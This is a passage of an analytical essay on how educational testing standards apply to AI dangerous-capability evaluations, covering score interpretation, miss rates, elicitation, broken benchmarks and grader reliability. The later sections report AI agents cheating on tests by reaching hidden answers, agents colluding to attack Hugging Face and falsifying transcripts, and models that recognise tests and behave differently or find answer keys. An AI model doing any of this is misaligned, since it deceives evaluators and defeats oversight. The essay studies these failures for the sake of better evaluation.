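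The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* changed "the new use" to "the new interpretation for that use" and added that the user must provide a rationale. This small change matters when two people use a score for the same decision but interpret it differently. Suppose a developer and a regulator both consult a virology score when deciding on a release. The developer treats it as a measure of written knowledge, and the regulator as a measure of how much the model would help a novice. Both must justify their interpretations, and the regulator will need much more evidence.

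A comparison by the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) shows that the 2014 edition also moved the chapter on test users out of the part on testing applications and added "rights" to its title. The text may change again. *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* (2025) describes a survey that asked people in the field for their views for the next revision.

### Who counts as a user

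Most people who use test scores never read the Standards, so the professional bodies also wrote a shorter guide, the Joint Committee on Testing Practices' *Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education* (first edition 1988, current edition 2004). It lists the duties of test makers alongside the matching duties of test users. For example, makers should explain how they set any passing score, and users should review that explanation. Makers should also encourage people to base decisions on several sources of information, and users should avoid basing a decision on a single score.

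The Code defines users broadly, to include people and agencies that select, administer or commission tests or make decisions from the scores. It also defines makers broadly, to include those who "set policies for testing programs" as well as those who write the questions. One organisation can be both a user and a maker. The Code gives the example of a state education agency that commissions a test, sets the policies that control its development, and then makes decisions from the scores.

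One of the user's duties seems to have become lighter between the 1988 and 2004 editions of the Code. In the list printed by Education Week (1988), users were to obtain evidence that a test was meeting its intended purpose. In 2004 they were to develop procedures for monitoring its use, with guidance from the test maker. The Code is aspirational rather than mandatory, and it covers only education, not tests for jobs or professional licences.

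### Carrying the roles over to AI

Neither document was written for AI models, so applying them here is an analogy. It works best for the benchmark author, who is a test maker and must tell users what the questions cover, how precise the scores are and what the scores are good for. An author who writes that a low score shows that a model is harmless has recommended a use and needs evidence for it. An author who recommends the benchmark only for comparing models needs less evidence, but must still warn against concluding from a low score that a model is harmless if people are likely to do so.

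An AI developer is a test maker when it writes its own benchmark and a score user when it runs someone else's. For instance, when xAI defined its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, it became responsible for showing that each benchmark could support that use, unless the benchmark's author had already done so.

A contracted evaluator administers tests and often writes them, while the developer that hires it is a user because it commissions the work and makes decisions based on the results. *The Responsibilities of Test Sponsors, Test Developers, Test Administrators, and Test Takers* treats the sponsor as a separate party, which is concerned with policy and gives the test maker the test's purpose and specifications. This division suits commissioned AI evaluations. If a developer pays for a one-week test of hacking ability, the evaluator has to report what one week could and could not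 reveal, and the developer has to defend any broader conclusion. Ideally, they agree on this before the work starts. The Joint Committee on Testing Practices similarly advises in *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers* that when the maker and user are different, the parties should clarify who is responsible for each part of testing.

A government institute that designs and runs its own evaluation has the duties of both a test maker and a test user. If it only passes the results to a developer, it has to defend its interpretation of them, but the release decision belongs to the developer. A regulator is a test user whenever it acts on a score. It also becomes a test maker, in the Code's sense, if it specifies the test that developers must run and the conditions for running it. It would then have to provide evidence that the test suits the purpose, and could not leave that to the academics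 who wrote the questions.

It is less clear what journalists must justify, because they do not select, commission or administer the test and make no official decision from it. But a reporter who writes that a model "cannot help make a pathogen" has interpreted a score, and may reach more readers than anyone else who does so. Reporters can reasonably be expected to repeat the limits that the test maker stated and to claim no more than the maker's evidence supports, but not to run an uplift trial themselves.

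Published rankings can do harm even when specialists object to them. In the 1980s the US Department of Education published a wall chart that ranked states by their average score on the SAT, a university admissions test. The averages covered only students who chose to take the test, so the groups were not comparable. The chair of the 1954 committee recalled that professional criticism never persuaded the department to drop the chart. An AI leaderboard has a similar fault if each developer chooses its own prompts, tools and number of attempts.

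### One score and five uses

According to the California State Personnel Board's summary of the 1999 edition, a test that serves several purposes needs evidence of technical quality for each. Suppose that an academic group wrote the 100-question written test of virology troubleshooting on which the model in the earlier example scored 35%. The group recommends the test for comparing models on this kind of question and has said nothing about other uses.

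| Use of the 35% | Who must justify it | Evidence needed | What the academic group still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the model against others | The academic group for the method, and whoever publishes the ranking for these particular models | Margins of error, comparable elicitation for every model, and checks for leaked questions | Evidence that rankings hold on a fresh set of questions |
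| Triggering deeper tests | Whoever sets the trigger score, usually the developer or an institute | Results from models that took both this test and a deeper one, to show how often the trigger misses a dangerous model | An account of the kinds of help that the questions leave out |
| Ruling out a threshold | The developer | Strong elicitation, coverage of the whole ability that the threshold describes, and evidence that links scores to real help | A warning, if people are likely to use the score this way |
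| Relaxing safeguards | The developer, and any outside body that approves the change | Everything that a rule-out claim needs, plus tests of the remaining safeguards and an estimate of the harm if the score is misleading | The same warning, and prompt correction of any scoring errors |
| Setting policy | The regulator or legislature | Evidence for every kind of model that the rule covers, and data on how developers respond to it | If it recommends the rule, its reasons for expecting the rule to work |

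Even when the test maker supports using the test to rank models, the score user must still justify each ranking. Suppose one model scored 35% on 100 questions and a rival scored 31%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.35 × 0.65 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 100), or about 6.6 percentage points. A 4-point gap could easily be chance, so nobody should publish this ranking, even if the test is good for ranking models in general. A gap of that size would need about 1,060 questions to reach the usual 95% standard, although comparing the models question by question could reduce the number.

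If a score of 30% triggers a deeper test, a model that scores 35% gets that test. Nobody has to rely on its score for reassurance, and a mistake may only lead to an unnecessary trial. But a model that scores 25% gets no further testing, so for that model the trigger has the effect of a rule-out claim. Whoever sets the trigger therefore needs to know how many dangerous models would fall below it.

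It is difficult to show with only a few models that a trigger score rarely misses dangerous ones. Suppose five earlier models gave novices real help in trials, and all five had scored above a 30% trigger. If those five were a random sample of dangerous models, a trigger that missed 45% of such models would still catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). It would take 29 dangerous models, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the trigger misses fewer than 10%. Developers replace their models too quickly for anyone to run that many trials, so the trigger needs a wide safety margin or other evidence, such as deeper tests of randomly chosen models that scored below it.

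Relaxing safeguards requires more evidence than the original rule-out claim did, even if the score is the same. This is because a developer that removes its biology filters based on a misleading score also loses the protection that would have limited the damage. The 2014 Standards allow that higher stakes may call for stronger evidence.

Evidence for a policy use must also cover the effects of the rule itself. In a statement on school testing that Viadero (2000) reported, AERA told policymakers and test makers to disclose the possible negative consequences of their programmes and to keep evaluating their impact. Lorrie Shepard, a past president of the association, described a tenth-grade exit test where performance keeps rising while more and more students are stuck in that grade. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the policy was working. A rule that exempted models scoring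 below 40% could have a comparable effect, because it would give developers a reason to stop elicitation early. Average scores might then fall without any change in what the models can do.

### Where the roles do not fit

An AI developer may write the test, supply the model and decide what the result means. Under the Code, such a developer owes every duty on both lists, but the independent check is lost. The work of testing is divided on the assumption that a user will look critically at the maker's evidence before relying on it, and a company that wants to release a product is unlikely to do this well with its own evidence.

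A state education agency may also have both roles, but it does not create the students. An AI developer trains the model, chooses the elicitation and can retrain the model after seeing the result. A student who wants a diploma has good reason to try hard, which is part of why examiners believe a low mark. The Code lists "performing at capacity" among the responsibilities of test-takers. A model can't be held to that responsibility, so the developer's elicitation has to take its place. But a low score on a dangerous capability usually makes it easier for the developer to release the model. The developer therefore has to show how hard it tried to elicit the capability, or let somebody with no interest in a low score do the elicitation.

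Confidential tests are also hard for outsiders to check. Evaluators have good reasons to keep questions secret, since published questions can end up in training data and some would help an attacker. The Joint Committee on Testing Practices addressed a milder version of this problem by asking test makers and users to protect test materials, and asking makers to give "qualified" users sample questions, manuals and score reports. AI evaluators could give vetted reviewers similar materials, but a foreign regulator or a journalist who sees only the final score would still be unable to check it.

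Secrecy of this kind can hide faults for a long time. The National Research Council describes American lawsuits over school tests in which only expert witnesses could see the questions and their testimony about quality was secret, so problems might never become public, especially if the challenge failed. NCME's *Testing Standards* mentions a similar tension between keeping scoring algorithms proprietary and users' need to evaluate them. A later user who can't see the evidence for a score can ask for access, gather new evidence or make a narrower claim that they can defend, such as "The developer reports 35% on a test that outsiders have not examined."

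The most serious mismatch is in whether the people harmed could complain. A student harmed by a school's misuse of an exam knows about the test and can complain, although the National Research Council found even this protection patchy, because families have to know their rights and find a lawyer. The victims of a biological attack or a cyberattack would have had no part in the test and would probably never learn that a score had influenced the release of the model involved.

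Exams for professional licences are a better comparison in this respect, because they also exist to protect patients and clients. Under a standard in the 1999 edition, the pass mark for such an exam should depend on the knowledge and skill needed for acceptable work, and should not be adjusted to control how many candidates pass. Likewise, an AI developer should not raise a threshold because its next model is about to cross it. But a licensing board asks candidates to prove that they can do something, and keeps those who fail out of the profession. A developer that makes a rule-out claim has to prove that its model can't do something, and if it treats a weak result as proof, the model is released to the public.

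### Whether the user's duty lets test makers off

This division could suit test makers, who can sell or publish a test, add a paragraph about its limits and blame users for whatever happens next. Users may also be unable to do their part. In *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin cite evidence that test users have difficulty understanding scores as the makers intended. The National Research Council says that many school administrators, teachers and policymakers had never heard of the Standards.

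Judging a test maker's evidence takes some skill. The chair of the 1954 committee described testing programmes that claim their scoring is accurate because two markers agree on 60% of the papers. In one case he had seen, 45% of students received a 3. A second marker who gave every paper a 3 without reading it would have agreed with the first 45% of the time, so 60% agreement is a poor result. A user could not tell this without knowing how the marks were distributed.

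The Standards still require test makers to support the uses they recommend and to state the limits of the test. Buros, which reviews published tests, asks the publisher for technical or theoretical grounds for the use the test maker intended. This answers the complaint in principle, but a warning does not stop anyone from misusing a test. In the 1970s South Carolina used fixed cutoff scores on the National Teacher Examination to certify new teachers. The Educational Testing Service, which made the exam, told the court that this use was improper, but the court allowed it in 1977.

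The test maker in that case had roughly followed the Standards, and giving it a heavier duty would not have helped the teachers. Only the state, which used the scores, could have changed the decision, and that is a good reason to hold the user responsible. The case is stronger still when the user is a large AI developer, because it can produce evidence that the benchmark's author can't. A school usually knows less about testing than the company that sells it an exam, but a developer often has more staff and computing power than the academics whose benchmark it runs, and it may be the only one with access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

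The objection is stronger for journalists, legislators and small regulators. They can rarely produce their own evidence, so the test maker's statement of limits may be all they have. Writing one takes little effort, and vague advice to "interpret with caution" is not enough. For the virology test, the test maker should state that the test has not been validated for showing that a model is harmless, and explain why. If developers keep citing the test as evidence of harmlessness, that reading has become a common interpretation under Standard 1.3, and a test maker who still says nothing has failed in a duty.

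Time is a further problem for both sides. The chair of the 1954 committee said the Standards were written with an orderly market in mind, where a test finds its uses over several years and comes with documentation when it goes on sale. He thought the rules could not work for testing programmes that politicians rush into operation, where he expected the documentation to arrive about two years after the scores had begun to affect people. Most AI models stay current for less than two years. If a release decision is due before the evidence for a score exists, the developer has to postpone the decision or justify it without relying on the score.

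Nobody enforces most of these responsibilities, even in education. According to the National Research Council, AERA and NCME had no procedure for monitoring whether their members complied, and the harshest penalty for an APA member appeared to be expulsion. George Madaus and his colleagues proposed an independent commission that would audit important testing programmes and publish its findings, but would have no power to regulate them or award a seal of approval. Such a commission would also help when one company both makes and uses an AI evaluation, provided that the commission could see the confidential tests.

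## Whether the score records what the model can do

The developer has to show that a 35% score on a virology test is about right for the model before anyone argues about what the score means for a novice. This is Kane's scoring inference. For a rule-out claim, the dangerous errors are those that lower the score, so an error's direction matters as much as its size.

### How much a low score proves

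Suppose a reviewer thinks, before any testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A harmless model scores low on the test 95% of the time. How much a low score should reassure the reviewer depends on a third number, the chance that a dangerous model would also score low. Call this the miss rate, m. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous after a low score is:

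0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8 × 0.95)

If m is 5%, the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%. If m is 40%, it is 0.08 / 0.84, or about 9.5%, which is about seven times as high. If m were 95%, dangerous and harmless models would score low equally often, so the reviewer's estimate would stay at 20%.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. With a prior of 50%, a low score leaves a 5% probability that the model has the capability if the test's miss rate is 5%, and about 30% if the miss rate is 40%. A test that gave good reassurance about an early model may therefore give much less about a later one, even if the test has not become worse.

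A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose there is a 20% prior probability that a model has a capability, and each test misses the capability 40% of the time. Two low scores reduce the probability to about 4% if the tests are independent, but it stays near 9.5% if refusals caused both scores.

Evaluators could estimate the miss rate by running their usual procedure on models that other evidence has shown to be capable and counting how many score low. Without such an estimate, a reviewer has to judge the miss rate from the quality of the testing.

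### Elicitation and refusals

Weak elicitation raises the miss rate directly. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models cope with unfamiliar interactive environments, the set-up changed the score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the tasks), and the higher figure OpenAI publicised came from a different one. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now plans to publish both kinds of result together.

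Both figures are useful. A standard harness is better for comparing models, since every model gets the same treatment. But someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the harness that works best, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to start from the higher figure.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, and that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the lower one. Restoring it would be reasonable in a table for customers, but the higher score is more relevant to a danger assessment, because OpenAI's staff, or anyone who stole the model, might be able to use that reasoning level.

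Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better marketing figures. They also complained that GPT-6 Astra's system card omitted even the number of items in one internal test. Dangerous-capability tests reverse the developer's incentive, because a low score makes release easier. One fair check is whether the developer tried as hard to raise its model's score on the dangerous tasks as on the ones it advertises.

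The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a difficult task on 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator who allows one attempt at each task like this will report a score near 5%, but a user who can recognise a working answer and keep trying will usually get one.

Refusals also lower the score if evaluators mark them as failures. If a model refuses 30% of the virology questions and gets half of the others right, its score is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. A version that never refused would score about 50% if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The refused questions may also be the ones that matter most, since a model is most likely to refuse questions that sound dangerous.

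Developers turn some safeguards off for dangerous-capability tests because safeguards can lower a model's score. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it estimates maximal cyber capabilities without the production classifiers, the filters meant to stop high-risk activity. Removing a filter does not remove refusals that the model learned in training, so a developer may also need a version with less safety training. Running that version and the original on the same questions would show how much of a low score comes from refusals.

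### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

Automatic grading can give wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming skill, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name,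 so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.

OpenAI audited problems on which a strong model had done badly, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit still shows that at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had serious faults. If none of those could be solved fairly, an ideal programmer would score at most about 84%. The best models had moved from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which looked like slowing progress but left them close to that maximum. Anyone who took the slowdown as a sign that models were reaching their limits would have been partly misled by faults in the tests.

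These faults raise the miss rate, whereas leaked answers inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so at least part of the material was in their training data.

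Leaked test answers do little to weaken most claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because they raise the score. The exception is a claim based on comparison with another model, such as the one Anthropic made for Claude Sonnet 5. If the reference model had seen the answers and the new one had not, the new model could be more capable and still score lower.

OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests reject correct work, as in the earlier benchmark. Others check too little and pass incomplete solutions, a fault that human reviewers found in 9.4% of all tasks.

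The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass honestly, no model could have scored above 70% without cheating. So some of the broken tasks must be passable, through incomplete work, a lucky guess or cheating. The Decoder reports that some models copied the correct solution from a project's history. With errors in both directions, a score of 80% could be too high or too low, and an auditor would have to check the individual tasks to find out which.

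### Unreliable graders

Many tasks have no simple answer key, so a person or another AI model has to judge the answers. A grader who fails some good answers and passes some bad ones tends to lower high scores and raise low ones. Suppose a grader fails 20% of good answers and passes 5% of bad ones. A model that really answers 60% of questions well gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. A model that answers only 10% well gets 12.5%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 50 percentage points to 37.5, which makes them harder to tell apart.

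One check is to have a second grader mark the same answers, but raw agreement can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose each of two graders passes 10% of answers, and they agree on 85% of them. If they had marked at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement above that level:

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

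On this scale 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so 0.17 is poor agreement. Passing answers are the ones that matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation, and of the answers that one grader passed, the other passed only a quarter.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover the main types of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Three AI models repeated his coding, and agreement among the four raters was high (0.834 on a similar scale). For scoring that decides whether a developer may deploy a model, he proposes a minimum of 0.80.

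Two graders can agree and both be wrong. The hidden tests in SWE-bench give the same mark every time, but this consistency did not correct their faults. Caban also cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. An evaluator who did not know this would take a score of 40% on those tasks as a sign of real ability.

Caban argues that errors compound across the stages of an evaluation. If creating the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating the users or environment loses 20%, and grading loses 25%, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, is left. He presents this as a heuristic, not a proven theorem, and he could not quantify the loss from grading for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. The heuristic is a useful reminder that good grading cannot make up for bad tasks. It is less useful for a rule-out claim, because one cannot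 tell from the percentage of lost signal whether the score is too high or too low.

### Cheating and the choice of construct

A model may also pass a test in a way that the test maker forbade or did not foresee. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, encountered this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In some runs, the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests or expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

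METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Completing tasks within the rules |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Performance in the runs where the model did not cheat |
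| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported | Getting a passing result by any available route |

The same model behaviour produces the three different results because each rule defines a different ability, so choosing a rule means choosing a construct. Someone who wants to know whether the model could replace an honest programmer needs the first rule, but an evaluator worried about an attacker may care little whether the model follows instructions, since an attacker would accept any method that works.

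Even so, 270 hours is not a good estimate of what an attacker would gain. The model exploited bugs in METR's tests, and a real task may offer no such shortcut. The figure is also far longer than the tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Counting cheating as failure can make the score too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding those runs is neutral only if they resemble the others, which they did not. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

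Even the model's ranking depends on the scoring rule. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far above Opus. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so part of the difference may come from how the test was written. The best remedy would be to repair the faulty tasks and rerun them, which would show whether the model could have solved them without cheating.

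METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but relying on the trend means assuming that the new model is not a sudden jump in capability, and detecting such a jump is one of the main reasons for testing each model separately.

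### When agents act on the test itself

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a more serious failure of the same kind. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask a model to exploit known software vulnerabilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging information, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answer keys.

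Many of these agents were working on tasks that could not be solved as written. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. Some were impossible by mistake, because the vulnerability did not allow the attack the task required. If all 198 were impossible, the highest score a model could reach without cheating would be 78%, and a reader who took 100% as the ceiling would underestimate a model that scored 70%.

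A pass also did not establish that an agent had exploited anything, because the scorer in OpenAI's internal version of the benchmark did not check how the agent had found the answer. The published version does check this. Most of the agents already had the expected answer by cheating, but they thought the internal scorer would check too, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. The attack did not raise their scores, since the answer alone was enough to pass.

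The offensive skill behind the break-in had no effect on the score. An evaluator who looked only at the results would have missed the test's most important evidence about cyber capability and might have credited agents with exploits they never carried out.

The usual statistics also failed, because a confidence interval for a benchmark score normally assumes independent runs, and here hundreds of agents shared their discoveries. Any score would describe the group, so nobody could infer from it how well one agent would do alone.

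The incident also made reading transcripts, the normal way to catch cheating, less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the changes they saw were small. The 7% is approximate because they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluators who rely on transcripts need a record that the model under test cannot alter.

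### What models do when they recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for particular files seem to have been the main clues. The researchers asked the model directly, so the result does not show that it thinks about being tested while it works.

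The model's reasoning during the tests is better evidence. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how somebody will grade the answer. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.84% to 29% of runs on four capability tests, and 62% and 76% of runs on two groups of alignment tests. On the capability tests, they found no run in which the model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment.

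If a model's output doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. Anthropic found these signs on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations, and the model's output often didn't mention it. Recognition can distort a score only if it changes the model's behaviour.

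Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) as that change. It is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble real use:

ED = rate in tests − rate in use

The definition does not require the model to be "aware" of anything. An average over test and use conditions cannot reveal the difference between them. A model that shows a behaviour in every test and never in use has the same average, 50%, as one that shows it half the time in both. Most evaluations sample only the test conditions, so they provide even less information about the difference.

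What survives depends on the claim:

- An existence claim survives. If a model completed a task in a test, it can complete that task under those conditions.
- A claim about frequency becomes weaker. If the direction of the differential is known, the test result still gives a limit on one side.
- A claim that a rate is below some limit may turn out to be the reverse of the truth, if the model suppresses the behaviour in tests.
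- If nobody can estimate the differential, the claim stays undetermined until somebody finds better evidence.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of test runs, below the developer's limit of 10% for real use. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −0.20 and the rate in real use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%, so a model that passed the test exceeds the limit.

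They did not measure a differential themselves. The closest real case is joint work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

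Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In one comparison, OpenAI found that models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. The models' beliefs about what was being tested helped explain the gap. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though their absolute rates did not match those in production.

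Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by taking real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, its estimates of the rates were overall no better than assuming no change from the previous model, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21.

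### Ability and inclination

Nearly all of this comparison between tests and production concerns propensity. It measures how often models deceive users or ignore warnings, and provides little evidence about whether they could help somebody build a weapon. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Unlike a typical user, someone who sets out to misuse a model may spend weeks producing the conversation that the sample missed. A model can therefore have a high level of dangerous capability and still show a low rate of harmful behaviour in production.

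The published change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar point about propensity. Six days after the first version, the company added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Cheating provides evidence of both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. How often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated reflects its inclinations and METR's instructions, but some of its shortcuts worked, which shows that it could find and use them. Similarly, the Hugging Face incident established that OpenAI's models could attack a real company when they had reduced safeguards, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

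A model that recognises a test can also get a higher capability score as a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. An inflated score is the less dangerous error when the aim is to rule out a capability. But a model can score low on purpose, and an evaluator who sees only the wrong answers may take them for a lack of ability. This raises the miss rate, and adding questions would not lower it.

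Vishwarupe and colleagues would settle such doubts by repeating the task in conditions that resemble real use. This is often impossible for a dangerous capability, because real use would mean an actual attempt to cause harm, so many rule-out claims would stay undetermined under their scheme. A successful run is much easier to interpret if the evaluator has excluded cheating, since a model cannot complete a task beyond its ability just because it knows someone is watching.

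## Whether the tasks add up to one capability

Even an accurate score covers only the tasks the model attempted. To say that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator has to generalize from those tasks to all the others that require it. That takes enough tasks of the right kinds and assumes that the tasks depend on a common capability.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the evaluator cannot exclude with 95% confidence:

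p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures therefore show only that the success rate is probably below 26%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and a user who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. This upper bound falls slowly as the evaluator adds attempts.

| Independent attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
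|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The meaning of the bound depends on how the attempts were sampled. Ten attempts at one task give a bound on the success rate for that task, with those prompts and tools. One attempt at each of ten randomly chosen tasks gives a bound on the average success rate across the set they came from. Ten failures would not rule out a model that always succeeded on a fifth of that set and failed the rest, because its average would be only 20%. If the ten tasks are close variations on four problems, the evaluator may in effect have only four observations, which would raise the bound to 53%. If the test maker chose tasks because they were easy to mark, the result applies only to tasks of that kind.

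METR's time horizons have this problem for long tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate at different task lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, the confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

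Five tasks can barely show whether a model is above or below 50%. A model that failed all five could have a success rate as high as 45% on tasks of that length, and one that passed all five could have a rate as low as 55%. With three passes, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. Repeating the same five tasks would show how reliably the model does them, but little about how it does on other long tasks. Beyond the longest task in the suite, the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so even a precise horizon would not show how well a model could plan weeks of laboratory work.

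### When a test stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the models that people want to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation was only somewhat less common among new benchmarks, at 42.9% for those less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old. Benchmarks usually saturate near the maximum score, but they can also saturate at lower scores.

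If one model scores 97% on a 100-question test and another scores 99%, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, as large as the difference itself. More questions of the same difficulty would help a little, but the test mainly needs harder ones. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that two models that both score 99% may have different capabilities if the test separates strong performers poorly. Similar scores on a saturated test are therefore weak evidence that a new model is "no more capable" than its predecessor.

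Tests can fail in the same way at the bottom of the scale. Two models may both score zero on a hard cyberattack task, even though one gave up at the first step and the other failed at the last. This is the worse problem for a rule-out claim, because the evaluator needs to know how close the model is to success. Partial credit for intermediate steps helps, as long as they include the ones that usually stop an attacker.

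A saturated test can still be useful for screening. If every recent model scores above 95% and a new one scores 60%, either the new model is weak or something went wrong with the elicitation.

### How benchmark authors choose their tasks

Most benchmark authors do not draw tasks at random from a defined set. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The selection began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, an AI model screened out more, and 29 experts made the final selection. The experts recorded how each article's authors defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and supported their claims.

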